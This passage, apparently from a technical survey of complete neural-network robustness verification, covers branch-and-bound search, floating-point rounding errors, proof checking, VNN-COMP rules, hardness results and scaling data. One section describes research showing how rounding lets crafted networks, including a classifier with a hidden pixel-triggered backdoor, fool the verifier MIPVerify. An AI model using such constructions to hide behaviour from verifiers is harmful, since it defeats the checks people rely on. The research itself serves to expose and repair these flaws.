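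On the six classifiers in the table, the strong attacks had already broken 13,430 images before BaB-Attack began, so its 88 new ones added 0.7%. The earlier attacks found over 99% of the breakable images if every remaining image is safe, but about 81% if none is, and only a complete search could narrow that range.

On another CIFAR-10 classifier, trained to be easy to verify, the strong attacks succeeded on 1,071 of the 6,086 correctly classified images, and α,β-CROWN proved the other 5,015 safe. The proofs showed that exact search had no further attacks to find, which the failed attacks alone could not have shown.

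### When rounding makes a proof wrong

Those proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the usual 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first, it gets 2020.

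A claimed attack can be checked by running the deployed network on it, but a verdict that no attack exists covers too many inputs to check this way. The verdict can be wrong because the verifier makes rounding errors, or because the deployed network rounds differently from the function the verifier analysed.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that one can find such errors systematically in ordinary trained networks. They attacked the verdicts of MIPVerify in three steps:

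1. Darken an image gradually until MIPVerify only just calls it robust. At a brightness lower by less than one part in ten million, it no longer does.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an input in the perturbation set with almost the smallest margin, which is now extremely close to zero.
3. Add tiny random changes, of at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, and keep those that lower the margin in the running network, until it becomes negative.

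A test on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each with five standard ways of computing a convolutional layer, gave 320 cases. In 82 of them, the network misclassified an input when run, even though MIPVerify had ruled out that misclassification. The fastest of the five methods, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of robustness, so the result does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong. In the hardest case they exploited, the margin before the random changes was 0.00032. An image with a smallest margin of 0.5 would be safe from errors of this size. For the same reason, looser verifiers are harder to exploit on a given network. The fast bounding method CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images safe but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove images with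 such small margins safe.

A malicious designer can make the errors much larger. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network with a ReLU whose input can reach ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If a solver adds the 1 to ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The network then appears to put every input in the same class, although it actually puts some in the other.

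They tested 500 variants of this network, each with 17 values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. An attack existed in all 8,500 cases, but MIPVerify reported every time that none did, whichever of three solvers it used.

Such large weights are easy to notice, but a designer can spread them over many layers. With 50 layers, weights of about 2.1 multiply to 2⁵⁴. All three solvers still gave wrong answers on these disguised networks in at least 92% of cases at the smallest ω, and in every case at larger values. Zombori and colleagues also added the construction to a normal digit classifier as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input pattern. The trigger was a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, and MIPVerify missed the backdoor completely. Adding very small random changes to the weights stops this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

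### Making the arithmetic safe

A safety margin, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, makes accidental errors less likely. But Jia and Rinard point out that it guarantees nothing, because a designer can scale a network's scores, and its rounding errors with them, by any factor. They discuss three stronger remedies.

The first option is to solve the mixed-integer program in exact fractions. Every step that produces the program, such as computing the ranges l and u, must then be exact too. Even so, the answer applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

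Directed rounding is more practical. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding errors can loosen a bound but never make it false. The bounds must also allow for the deployed network's own rounding if the proof is to cover that network. The proof then holds only for certain ways of running the network, and switching to a faster convolution method or a less precise number format can invalidate it.

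The third remedy changes the network so that rounding errors cannot build up. Suppose all weights and ReLU outputs are multiples of 1/16. Their products, and sums of those products, are then multiples of 1/256 (about 0.0039). If the computer's error in a sum is at most 0.001, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. However, this remedy requires a restricted kind of network, and researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

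### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs built for speed, so proving their code correct is usually infeasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier produces a proof for each verdict and a much simpler program checks it.

The proof has the same shape as the search tree. At each split, the checker confirms that the two branches cover both modes of the ReLU. At each leaf, it uses a short list of multipliers to verify that no input satisfies all the conditions, including the condition that the attack succeeds, much as β-CROWN's multipliers can show that a node is infeasible. In the toy network with both ReLUs on, multiplying the conditions −x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0 each by 1 and adding them gives −1 ≥ 0, which is impossible. A solver may take a long time to find the multipliers,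 but checking them requires only multiplication and addition.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof production to Marabou and tested it on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou proved 113 properties, and the proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 of the proofs. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed, in under 20 seconds each, that none of the 77 contained a violation. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, even though 16 of its proofs failed the check.

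Recording the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took less time than the original search. But Marabou ran without the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% excludes any slowdown from losing those methods. The proofs also did not cover Marabou's preprocessing step.

Proof size is another difficulty. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of ReLUs. But the evidence at each leaf can stay small. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), a contradiction among linear inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them. The example above has one variable and uses two inequalities.

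A checker that rounds numbers could accept a false proof. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a checker that works in exact fractions, so the decision to discard a node no longer depends on a solver's numerical tolerances. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities and multipliers. Other papers prove the checker correct or use software that mathematicians already trust. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) mentions a verified checker in the proof system Imandra that can import Marabou's proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to check evidence produced by outside solvers.

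An exact checker removes the verifier's rounding errors but not those of the deployed network. Even if it confirms that the smallest margin is 0.0000001 in exact arithmetic, the deployed network could still misclassify an input. A complete guarantee needs both a checked proof and bounds that account for the deployed network's rounding errors.

### Stricter checks on attacks in 2026

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a claimed attack is real. The annual verification competition VNN-COMP used to accept attacks that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one program could correctly prove that no attack exists within ε while another received credit for an attack just outside it.

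Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a stricter rule. The input must now lie exactly within the stated limits. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and sort the attacks by the result:

- If the outputs meet the condition for an attack exactly, the attack counts as correct and refutes any program that called the problem safe.
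- If they miss the condition by at most 0.0001, the program still gets full points, but the attack does not count against the others.

The distinction matters because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Under these rules, a program can report that no attack exists without giving a written proof. If programs disagree, the one that reports an attack must produce it.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its results, so an attack very close to the boundary may count as valid with one version of the software and not with another.

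## Why the worst case is exhaustive search

The full search tree for k unstable ReLUs has 2^k leaves and 2^(k+1) − 1 nodes in total. Good bounds often discard most of that tree, but they aren't guaranteed to, and without them each additional unstable ReLU doubles the work. The table shows how long the leaves alone would take at a million per second, more than 400 times β-CROWN's rate in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

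| Unstable ReLUs | Leaves | Time at a million leaves per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |

Faster hardware hardly changes this. A thousand such machines working in parallel could handle only about ten more ReLUs in the same time.

### A network on which pruning hardly helps

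It is easy to build a network that forces the search to visit a large part of the tree. Take the first two ReLUs of the three-ReLU network and make n copies of the pair, each with its own two inputs pᵢ and qᵢ between −1 and 1. Let the margin be

m = 2n + δ − Σ [ReLU(pᵢ + qᵢ) + ReLU(pᵢ − qᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the n copies and δ lies between 0 and 1.

The outputs of the two ReLUs in a copy sum to at most 2. When both are on, the sum is 2pᵢ, and when only one is on, it is pᵢ + qᵢ or pᵢ − qᵢ. The smallest margin is therefore exactly δ, and no attack exists.

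The triangle relaxation cannot see this. It lets the two outputs of an untouched copy add up to 3, so each such copy lowers the bound by 1 and the root's bound is δ − n. Splitting one ReLU of the copy helps on only one side:

| Fixed ReLUs in the copy | Largest true sum | Largest relaxed sum |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 |
| one on | 2 | 3 |
| one off | 2 | 2 |
| both on | 2 | 2 |
| one on, the other off | 2 | 2 |

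With the first ReLU on, for example, the relaxation can choose pᵢ = qᵢ = 1. The first output is then correctly 2, but the triangle still allows the second to be 1 instead of 0. We call a copy finished once its relaxed sum is correct. Finishing a copy takes three leaves: one with the first ReLU off, one with both ReLUs on, and one with the first on and the second off.

The whole tree needs at least 3ⁿ leaves, whatever the order of the splits. Real inputs produce all 3ⁿ combinations of the modes on–on, on–off and off–on across the n copies, and each combination must fall in some leaf. A leaf's bound is δ minus the number of unfinished copies, which is positive only if every copy is finished. A finished copy has either both ReLUs fixed on or at least one fixed off, so it agrees with only one of the three modes. Each leaf can therefore hold at most one of the 3ⁿ combinations.

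With 20 copies, the network has 40 ReLUs and the search needs 3²⁰ leaves, or about 3.5 billion. That is far fewer than the full tree's 1.1 trillion, but the number still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.73 per ReLU instead of 2. At a million leaves per second, the search takes 58 minutes for 40 ReLUs and 385,000 years for 80.

Solved separately, the copies take five nodes each, so 100 nodes prove that none of the 20 sums exceeds 2, and adding up the results completes the proof. The tree is wasteful because it repeats the proof for the second copy in every branch of the first, the proof for the third in every branch of the first two, and so on. Learned clauses do not prevent this repetition, because a clause derived from a discarded node rules out at most one of the 3ⁿ combinations. The verifier would still have to derive 3ⁿ clauses, unless it also used them as cuts to tighten the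 relaxation.

### What makes the same network easy

A larger safety margin lets the yes/no search stop earlier. If δ = 10.5, a node with ten unfinished copies already has a bound of 0.5, so the search can leave ten of the copies alone. In general, if δ lies strictly between the whole numbers r and r + 1, the smallest possible tree has 3^(n − r) leaves. For 20 copies the numbers are:

| Smallest margin δ | Leaves needed to rule out an attack |
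|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 5.5 | 14,348,907 |
| 10.5 | 59,049 |
| 15.5 | 243 |
| 20.5 | 1 |

A search for the exact smallest margin needs all 3ⁿ leaves for every value of δ, because it can discard a node only if the node's bound reaches the incumbent, which is never below δ. Accepting an error of 0.9 would not reduce this number, because a single unfinished copy leaves a gap of 1.

A better relaxation removes the difficulty. The earlier inequality for this pair of ReLUs, which bounds the sum of their outputs by pᵢ + 1, limits every copy to its true maximum of 2. With these twenty inequalities, the root's bound is δ, and the search ends after one node instead of producing 3.5 billion leaves.

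Integer programming has similar examples. *Branch-and-Bound versus Lift-and-Project Relaxations in Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) constructs a problem with n variables for which every branch-and-bound tree that solves it has more than 2^((n−1)/6) leaves. With 121 variables, that is about a million leaves. Lift-and-project tightens a relaxation by considering variables jointly, and two rounds of it describe the same problem's integer solutions exactly.

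### Turning a logical formula into a network

The copies are hard only for searches with weak bounds. A limit that applies to every method comes from Katz and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a successful attack is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on every input. This theorem and the others below are about the hardest networks of a given size, not typical trained networks.

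The proof translates 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", each joining three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. If every formula had a network of similar size in which an attack exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied, a fast program for finding attacks would also solve 3-SAT.

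Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact translation with four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the values of the three parts of a clause, where a plain variable has the value x and a negated one 1 − x. The clause then adds

(2/3)·[ReLU(s₁ − ½) + ReLU(s₂ − ½) + ReLU(s₃ − ½)] − ReLU((s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − 1)/3)

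to the network's output. If one part is true and the others are false, this equals 1/3 − 0. With two true parts it is 2/3 − 1/3, and with three it is 1 − 2/3. A satisfied clause therefore always contributes 1/3, and an unsatisfied one contributes 0.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so we have to rule out that a fractional input does better. Let D be the sum of the distances from s₁, s₂ and s₃ to the nearest whole number. The expression above is equal to

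min((s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3, 1/3) − D/3.

Now round every input to the nearest whole number. If this satisfies the clause, the clause contributes 1/3 afterwards, and it cannot have contributed more before. If it leaves the clause unsatisfied, all three parts were rounded down to 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = D and the contribution before rounding was at most 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and for c clauses the largest output is exactly

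(c − smallest possible number of unsatisfied clauses)/3.

To state this as an attack, let the margin be (c − ½)/3 minus the output, and let the perturbation set be the box of radius ε = ½ around the point where every input is ½. The smallest margin is −1/6 if the formula can be satisfied and at least 1/6 if it cannot.

For example, three variables allow eight different clauses, one for each way of negating them. Every assignment violates exactly one of the eight, so the formula's 32-ReLU network has a maximum output of 7/3 and a smallest margin of 1/6. If we replace "A or B or C" with a second copy of another clause, setting all three variables to false satisfies every clause, and the smallest margin drops to −1/6. Soltanalian checked the expression for the maximum against a mixed-integer solver on 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs. The two agreed to within 10⁻¹⁴.

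### Repairs to the original proof

The proof by Katz and colleagues used a similar translation, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in it. One concerns fractional inputs. Katz and colleagues tried to keep each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring

ReLU(τ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + τ)

to lie between 0 and a small number τ. But for τ = 0.1 and x = 0.5 both ReLUs are off and the sum is 0, so the condition allows exactly the kind of input it was meant to exclude. Sälzer and Lange instead require ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) to equal ½, which holds only at x = 0 and x = 1 when x lies between them.

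The other gap is in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the attack itself as the short proof, but did not show that there is always a successful input whose numbers are short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Once it is fixed, a linear program finds a suitable input in polynomial time, and a standard result about linear programs limits the length of its numbers, so the theorem holds.

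The same argument shows that exact search takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, even as the rest of the problem grows. The difficulty comes from ReLUs whose modes the search has to branch on.

### How fast the running time must grow

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial time, but not running times between polynomial and exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that is also unproved, rules out most of those too. Under this hypothesis, the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a known result extends this to the number of clauses.

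With four ReLUs per clause, the worst-case time for finding an attack must then grow exponentially with the number k of ReLUs. In this sense, trying all 2^k patterns is close to the best possible. But the hypothesis does not fix the base of the exponential. A method that took 1.1^k steps would be compatible with it and could handle 200 ReLUs in about 190 million steps.

### Simple networks and small perturbations

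Restricting the network's design does not remove the hard cases. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard if every weight and bias is one of three numbers (zero, one positive and one negative) or if each unit has at most two inputs with non-zero weights, though those proofs use more layers. They point out that practical networks easily meet such requirements. A standard design can therefore contain a hard instance, but the proofs do not show that training produces one.

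Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, extended the result for one hidden layer to perturbation sets of any shape, as long as the set contains a small ball. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights, and ask whether its nodes can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete. The network has one input xᵢ per node, and each edge between nodes i and j, with weight w, contributes

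w·[ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)] = w·|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If the inputs in one group are 1 and the others are 0, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Suppose the edge between A and B has weight 3, and the edges from each of them to C have weight −2. Putting A alone in one group gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the network's output is 1 at (1, 0, 0). At any other input, the output is a sum of such totals with nonnegative weights, so it can be positive only if some division has a positive total.

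Multiplying all the inputs by 0.001 multiplies the output by 0.001 and leaves its sign unchanged, so the question is as hard for a tiny perturbation set as for a large one. Adding biases can move the construction to any point. Froese and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer and not from the shape of the set.

The construction is far from a typical image classifier, though. It needs a point in the perturbation set where the margin is zero and every ReLU is at its switching threshold. No ReLU therefore becomes stable as the set shrinks around that point, whereas some do in ordinary networks.

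Sälzer and Lange had already covered the case of one hidden layer and one output for the unit box, although Froese, Grillo and Skutella describe it as previously open. Sälzer and Lange's proof concerns whether the output can equal a particular number. That number is also the largest possible output, so the same proof works for whether the output can be at least that number.

### Approximate answers

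In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed that even approximating the size of the smallest successful perturbation is hard under the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute input changes. Accepting a rough answer may therefore not avoid exponential time. Let r₀ be the size of that perturbation and r a size that a verifier has proved safe. The approximation ratio r₀/r is 1 when the answer is exact and grows as the proof becomes weaker.

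Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n ReLUs, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 ReLUs, ln n is about 9.2, though the theorem describes growth and does not apply to any single size. It shows that even a guarantee that loosens as networks grow can be impossible to achieve in polynomial time. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering all items with as few sets as possible. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even algorithms that take 2^(o(n^a)) time cannot give this guarantee, for some fixed a between 0 and 1. Because a may be small, this lower bound is weaker than one that requires fully exponential time.

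The same paper shows that such a theorem predicts little about particular networks. Weng and colleagues also introduced two fast bounding methods. On small networks, the perturbation sizes these methods proved safe were within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact distances Reluplex computed, and the methods took less than a ten-thousandth of the time. Reluplex measures distance by the maximum norm, so the comparison does not test the L1 theorem directly.

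*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's largest output within any multiplicative factor, however large. If the maximum is either zero or positive, any such approximation would reveal which, because a multiple of zero is still zero. This argument depends on where zero lies in the output range, so it leaves open whether one could find the smallest margin to within a fixed additive error.

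Soltanalian's construction addresses that case. A theorem by Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. With the decision threshold halfway between the two kinds of formula, the smallest margin for a formula with c clauses is −c/60 for the first kind and at least c/60 for the second. For 600 clauses, which take 2,400 ReLUs, the smallest margin is either exactly −10 or at least 10. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always tell the two kinds apart, even though the gap widens as the network grows.

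### Networks with few inputs

As the earlier bound for a single layer showed, a network with few inputs can have far fewer than 2^k activation patterns. A layer of 100 ReLUs on two inputs has at most 5,051, whereas 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. More generally, n ReLUs on d inputs produce at most about n^d regions, and each further hidden layer can divide every one of them into another n^d. Counting the output layer, as Froese and colleagues do in the 2026 paper, a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ones, so the number of regions is at most of the order of

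n^((ℓ−1)d).

The collision-avoidance networks have 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The exact form of the bound allows about 2.4 million regions per layer, or (2.4 million)⁶ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ in total. This is a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰, but still far too many to enumerate.

Counting the regions a network actually has is also hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that exact counting is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that even approximate counting is hard with two or more. A verifier therefore has no general quick way to predict how long enumeration would take.

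A better algorithm might confine the exponential growth to d. For 5 inputs and 1,000 ReLUs in one hidden layer, an algorithm that took 2^d·n² steps would need 32 million, compared with 10¹⁵ for one that took n^d. Problems that have an algorithm of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable.

For a related problem, the exponential part of the running time need not depend on the number of ReLUs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found an algorithm that decides whether a single ReLU layer ever sends two different inputs to the same output. It takes (d + 1)^d steps, up to a polynomial factor.

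Under a standard assumption about fixed-parameter problems, any algorithm for finding attacks has a running time whose exponent grows with the number of inputs, d. Froese and colleagues prove this in the 2026 paper by starting from a form of the clique problem, in which a graph's nodes are divided into groups and the task is to pick one node from each group so that every two chosen nodes are connected. The obvious method tries every combination, so the exponent in its running time is the number of groups, and no known method avoids such growth. The proof turns this problem into a network with one hidden layer whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the number of groups. NP-hardness proofs usually let the number of inputs grow freely, so they don't rule out fast algorithms for small d.

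Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any exact algorithm for a fixed number of layers ℓ needs n^(Ω(d)) time in the worst case, where Ω(d) means at least some constant times the number of inputs d. For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must likewise grow in proportion to ℓ. Enumerating the regions is therefore essentially optimal. A better algorithm might reduce the exponent by a constant factor, but the exponent would still grow with d or ℓ.

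Depth can make the search hard even for a network with one input variable. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Each repeated application doubles the number of linear pieces on this interval, so ten layers with two ReLUs each produce 1,024 pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output of a network with one input variable is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited.

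### Random noise on the weights

The hard networks so far have carefully chosen weights, such as exactly 2/3 or −1. Perhaps a small random change to each weight would destroy the structure that makes them hard. Smoothed analysis tests this possibility. An adversary picks the worst instance, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise. It explains why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

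Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that noise does not make exact verification easy in the same way. The theorem covers networks whose original weights lie between −1 and 1, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, added to every weight and bias. It assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Under that assumption, no exact verifier has a polynomial average running time for every choice of the original network. The proof needs only networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per ReLU.

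The proof uses the gap of c/60, or about 0.017c, on either side of the decision threshold, where c is the number of clauses. The network has about 14c weights and biases, so the total effect of the noise grows in proportion to c, but the average effect on the output is at most about 0.009c anywhere in the input box. The total effect of many independent changes is rarely much larger than its average, so the chance that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−c/8), or less than 0.04% for 64 clauses. A verifier that was fast on noisy networks could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, by translating the formula into a network, adding the noise, and running the verifier.

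In the ordinary translation, a single unsatisfied clause changes the answer, and the gap stays at 1/6 however many clauses there are. This would not be enough, because the combined noise of a large network can exceed 1/6.

The theorem rules out the explanation that exact verification is hard only for networks with perfectly aligned weights. It does not cover weights that are random from the start or produced by training, because an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and noise might still help a particular verifier on a particular kind of network.

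### How large the trees themselves must be

The hardness theorems limit how fast an algorithm can run, but they rest on unproved assumptions. Researchers in integer programming have proved lower bounds on the size of the branch-and-bound tree without such assumptions. These bounds hold even if the program always makes the best possible splits.

In the simplest examples, the search splits on one variable at a time. Suppose 41 variables, each 0 or 1, must add up to 20.5. This is impossible, but the relaxation allows fractions, so it can still reach 20.5 until the search has fixed at least 21 variables. Every leaf is therefore at least 21 levels deep, and the tree has at least 2²¹ leaves, or about two million. Splitting on the sum instead, into "at most 20" and "at least 21", would end the search at once.

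*Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) has an example closer to the copied ReLU pairs. It combines b independent blocks of variables into one problem and proves that any tree that splits on single variables needs at least 2^(b+1) − 1 nodes. As with the ReLU pairs, the tree must handle each block again in every branch of the others.

More general splits, such as the one on the sum, do not always help. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021) shows that some problems need exponentially large trees even when the search can split on any whole-number combination of the variables. One is the cross-polytope, which is a cube with each of its 2ⁿ corners cut off by a separate inequality. Only the cube's corners have whole-number coordinates, so the search must prove that no solution remains.

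If one leaf of the tree covered two corners, it would also cover their midpoint, because each side of a split is convex. That midpoint has at least one coordinate equal to ½ and survives the cuts, so the leaf would not be empty and the proof would be incomplete. Each of the 2ⁿ corners therefore needs its own leaf. Dey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, exponential trees are still necessary after Gaussian noise is added to the coefficients. They also prove an exponential lower bound for a travelling salesman problem.

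The cross-polytope needs 2ⁿ inequalities just to describe it, so its tree is not large compared with the problem's own description. Gläser and Pfetsch (2023), in *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation*, were the first to avoid this weakness. They use the fact that a graph cannot contain k nodes that are all connected to each other if k − 1 colours are enough to colour it with no two connected nodes alike. For programs that express this fact in L bits, every tree has a size of at least roughly

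2^(L^(1/12)).

This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but slowly at first. Ignoring constants, it is only about 9 for a program of a million bits. Gläser and Pfetsch also show that certain random logical formulas, with high probability, require trees larger than any polynomial, so hard cases are not limited to carefully built examples.

None of these lower bounds carries over automatically to ReLU networks. An NP-hardness proof translates one problem into another with the same answer, but the size of the search tree also depends on the relaxation, which can change in the translation. For example, a split in an integer program can fix a variable at exactly 0 or 1, but splitting ReLU(x − ½) in Soltanalian's network only restricts x to one half of its range. The ReLU encoding also has continuous variables, while the problems above allow only whole-number variables.

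The copied ReLU pairs show directly, without any unproved assumption, that a search using the triangle relaxation needs at least 3ⁿ leaves in the worst case. For tighter relaxations, a general argument gives a weaker lower bound.

If NP ≠ coNP, as most researchers believe, no relaxation with bounds that can be checked in polynomial time keeps the search tree to polynomial size for every safe network, even with perfect splits. This includes joint relaxations of many ReLUs. A polynomial-size tree with such bounds would be a short proof that the network is safe. Because finding attacks is NP-complete, short proofs for every safe network would imply short proofs for every "no" answer to a problem in NP, which would mean NP = coNP.

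## How the cost grows with the number of ReLUs in practice

The hardness theorems concern the worst-case network of each size. Some trained networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs take seconds to search, while others with a few hundred take many minutes.

### Total and unstable ReLUs

Tjeng and colleagues measured five MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. All five had robust training, either on PGD attacks or on a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The last three columns give averages per image.

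| Classifier | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 8 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 2 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 136 s |
| One layer of 500 | provable bound | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 312 s |
| Two layers of 200 | PGD attacks | 400 | 55 | 87 | 3.7 s |

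Across the five networks, average time has a rank correlation of about zero with the total number of ReLUs and 0.6 with the number of unstable ones. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. About 60% of the ReLUs in the smaller network were unstable, compared with less than 1% in the larger one.

Five networks are a small sample, and the number of unstable ReLUs does not fully explain how many nodes the search needs. The large convolutional network and the single-layer network both have about 300 unstable ReLUs, but the search needed 8 nodes on the large network and 4,641 on the single-layer one. This is probably because bounds on the final scores eliminated an average of 6.9 classes per image in the large network and none in the single-layer one.

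The averages are also unrepresentative because the number of nodes varies greatly between images. On the large network, 99% of the images needed at most one node, but the hardest needed 20,784. On the small network trained with PGD, at least half the images needed no branching, but one in twenty needed more than 3,500 nodes.

When the tree is this small, computing the ranges of the ReLUs' inputs takes most of the time. On the small network with 121 unstable ReLUs, that step took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds and the search took 0.08. Tjeng and colleagues could therefore run all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processor cores. This gave the error of 4.38% mentioned earlier, the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1.

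That speed depended on computing the ranges only over the perturbation set. Using ranges valid for every possible image raised the average to about 650 nodes and the time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting the hour it took to compute the reusable ranges.

### What drives the unstable count

Looser ranges make more ReLUs count as unstable, and the effect grows with depth. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) compared interval arithmetic with the verifier's own tighter ranges on a digit classifier with three ReLU layers. The tighter ranges left 61, 185 and 32 unstable ReLUs in the three layers, while interval arithmetic left 61, 188 and 70, more than twice as many in the third layer.

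For a fixed network, the number of unstable ReLUs also grows with ε, sometimes abruptly. Tjeng and colleagues found that it rises sharply above ε = 0.102 in the small convolutional classifier trained on a provable bound for ε = 0.1. Training apparently kept ReLUs stable only up to about the ε used in the bound. The single-layer network and the one with two layers of 200 units showed no such jump.

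The pattern is different if each network is trained for the ε at which it is tested. The next table shows four networks with the small convolutional design.

| ε | Unstable ReLUs | Nodes | Error without attack | Exact error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 2 | 1.89% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 16 | 4.23% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 151 | 32 | 11.40% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 57 | 26.13% | 48.98% |

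Training kept the number of unstable ReLUs nearly constant as ε quadrupled, but the networks became much less accurate. The average number of nodes still rose about thirtyfold, so something other than the number of unstable ReLUs made the search harder.

### From instant to hopeless

A larger ε also loosens the relaxation, even if no further ReLU becomes unstable. The copied ReLU pairs from the previous section show this effect alone. Let each input range from −ε to ε, and let the margin for n copies be

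m = 0.3n − Σ [ReLU(pᵢ + qᵢ) + ReLU(pᵢ − qᵢ)].

Every ReLU is unstable at every ε. In the network, the two outputs of each copy sum to at most 2ε, so the true minimum is n(0.3 − 2ε) and an attack exists once ε exceeds 0.15. The triangle relaxation allows a sum of up to 3ε, so the lower bound at the root is n(0.3 − 3ε), which proves safety without branching if ε is below 0.1.

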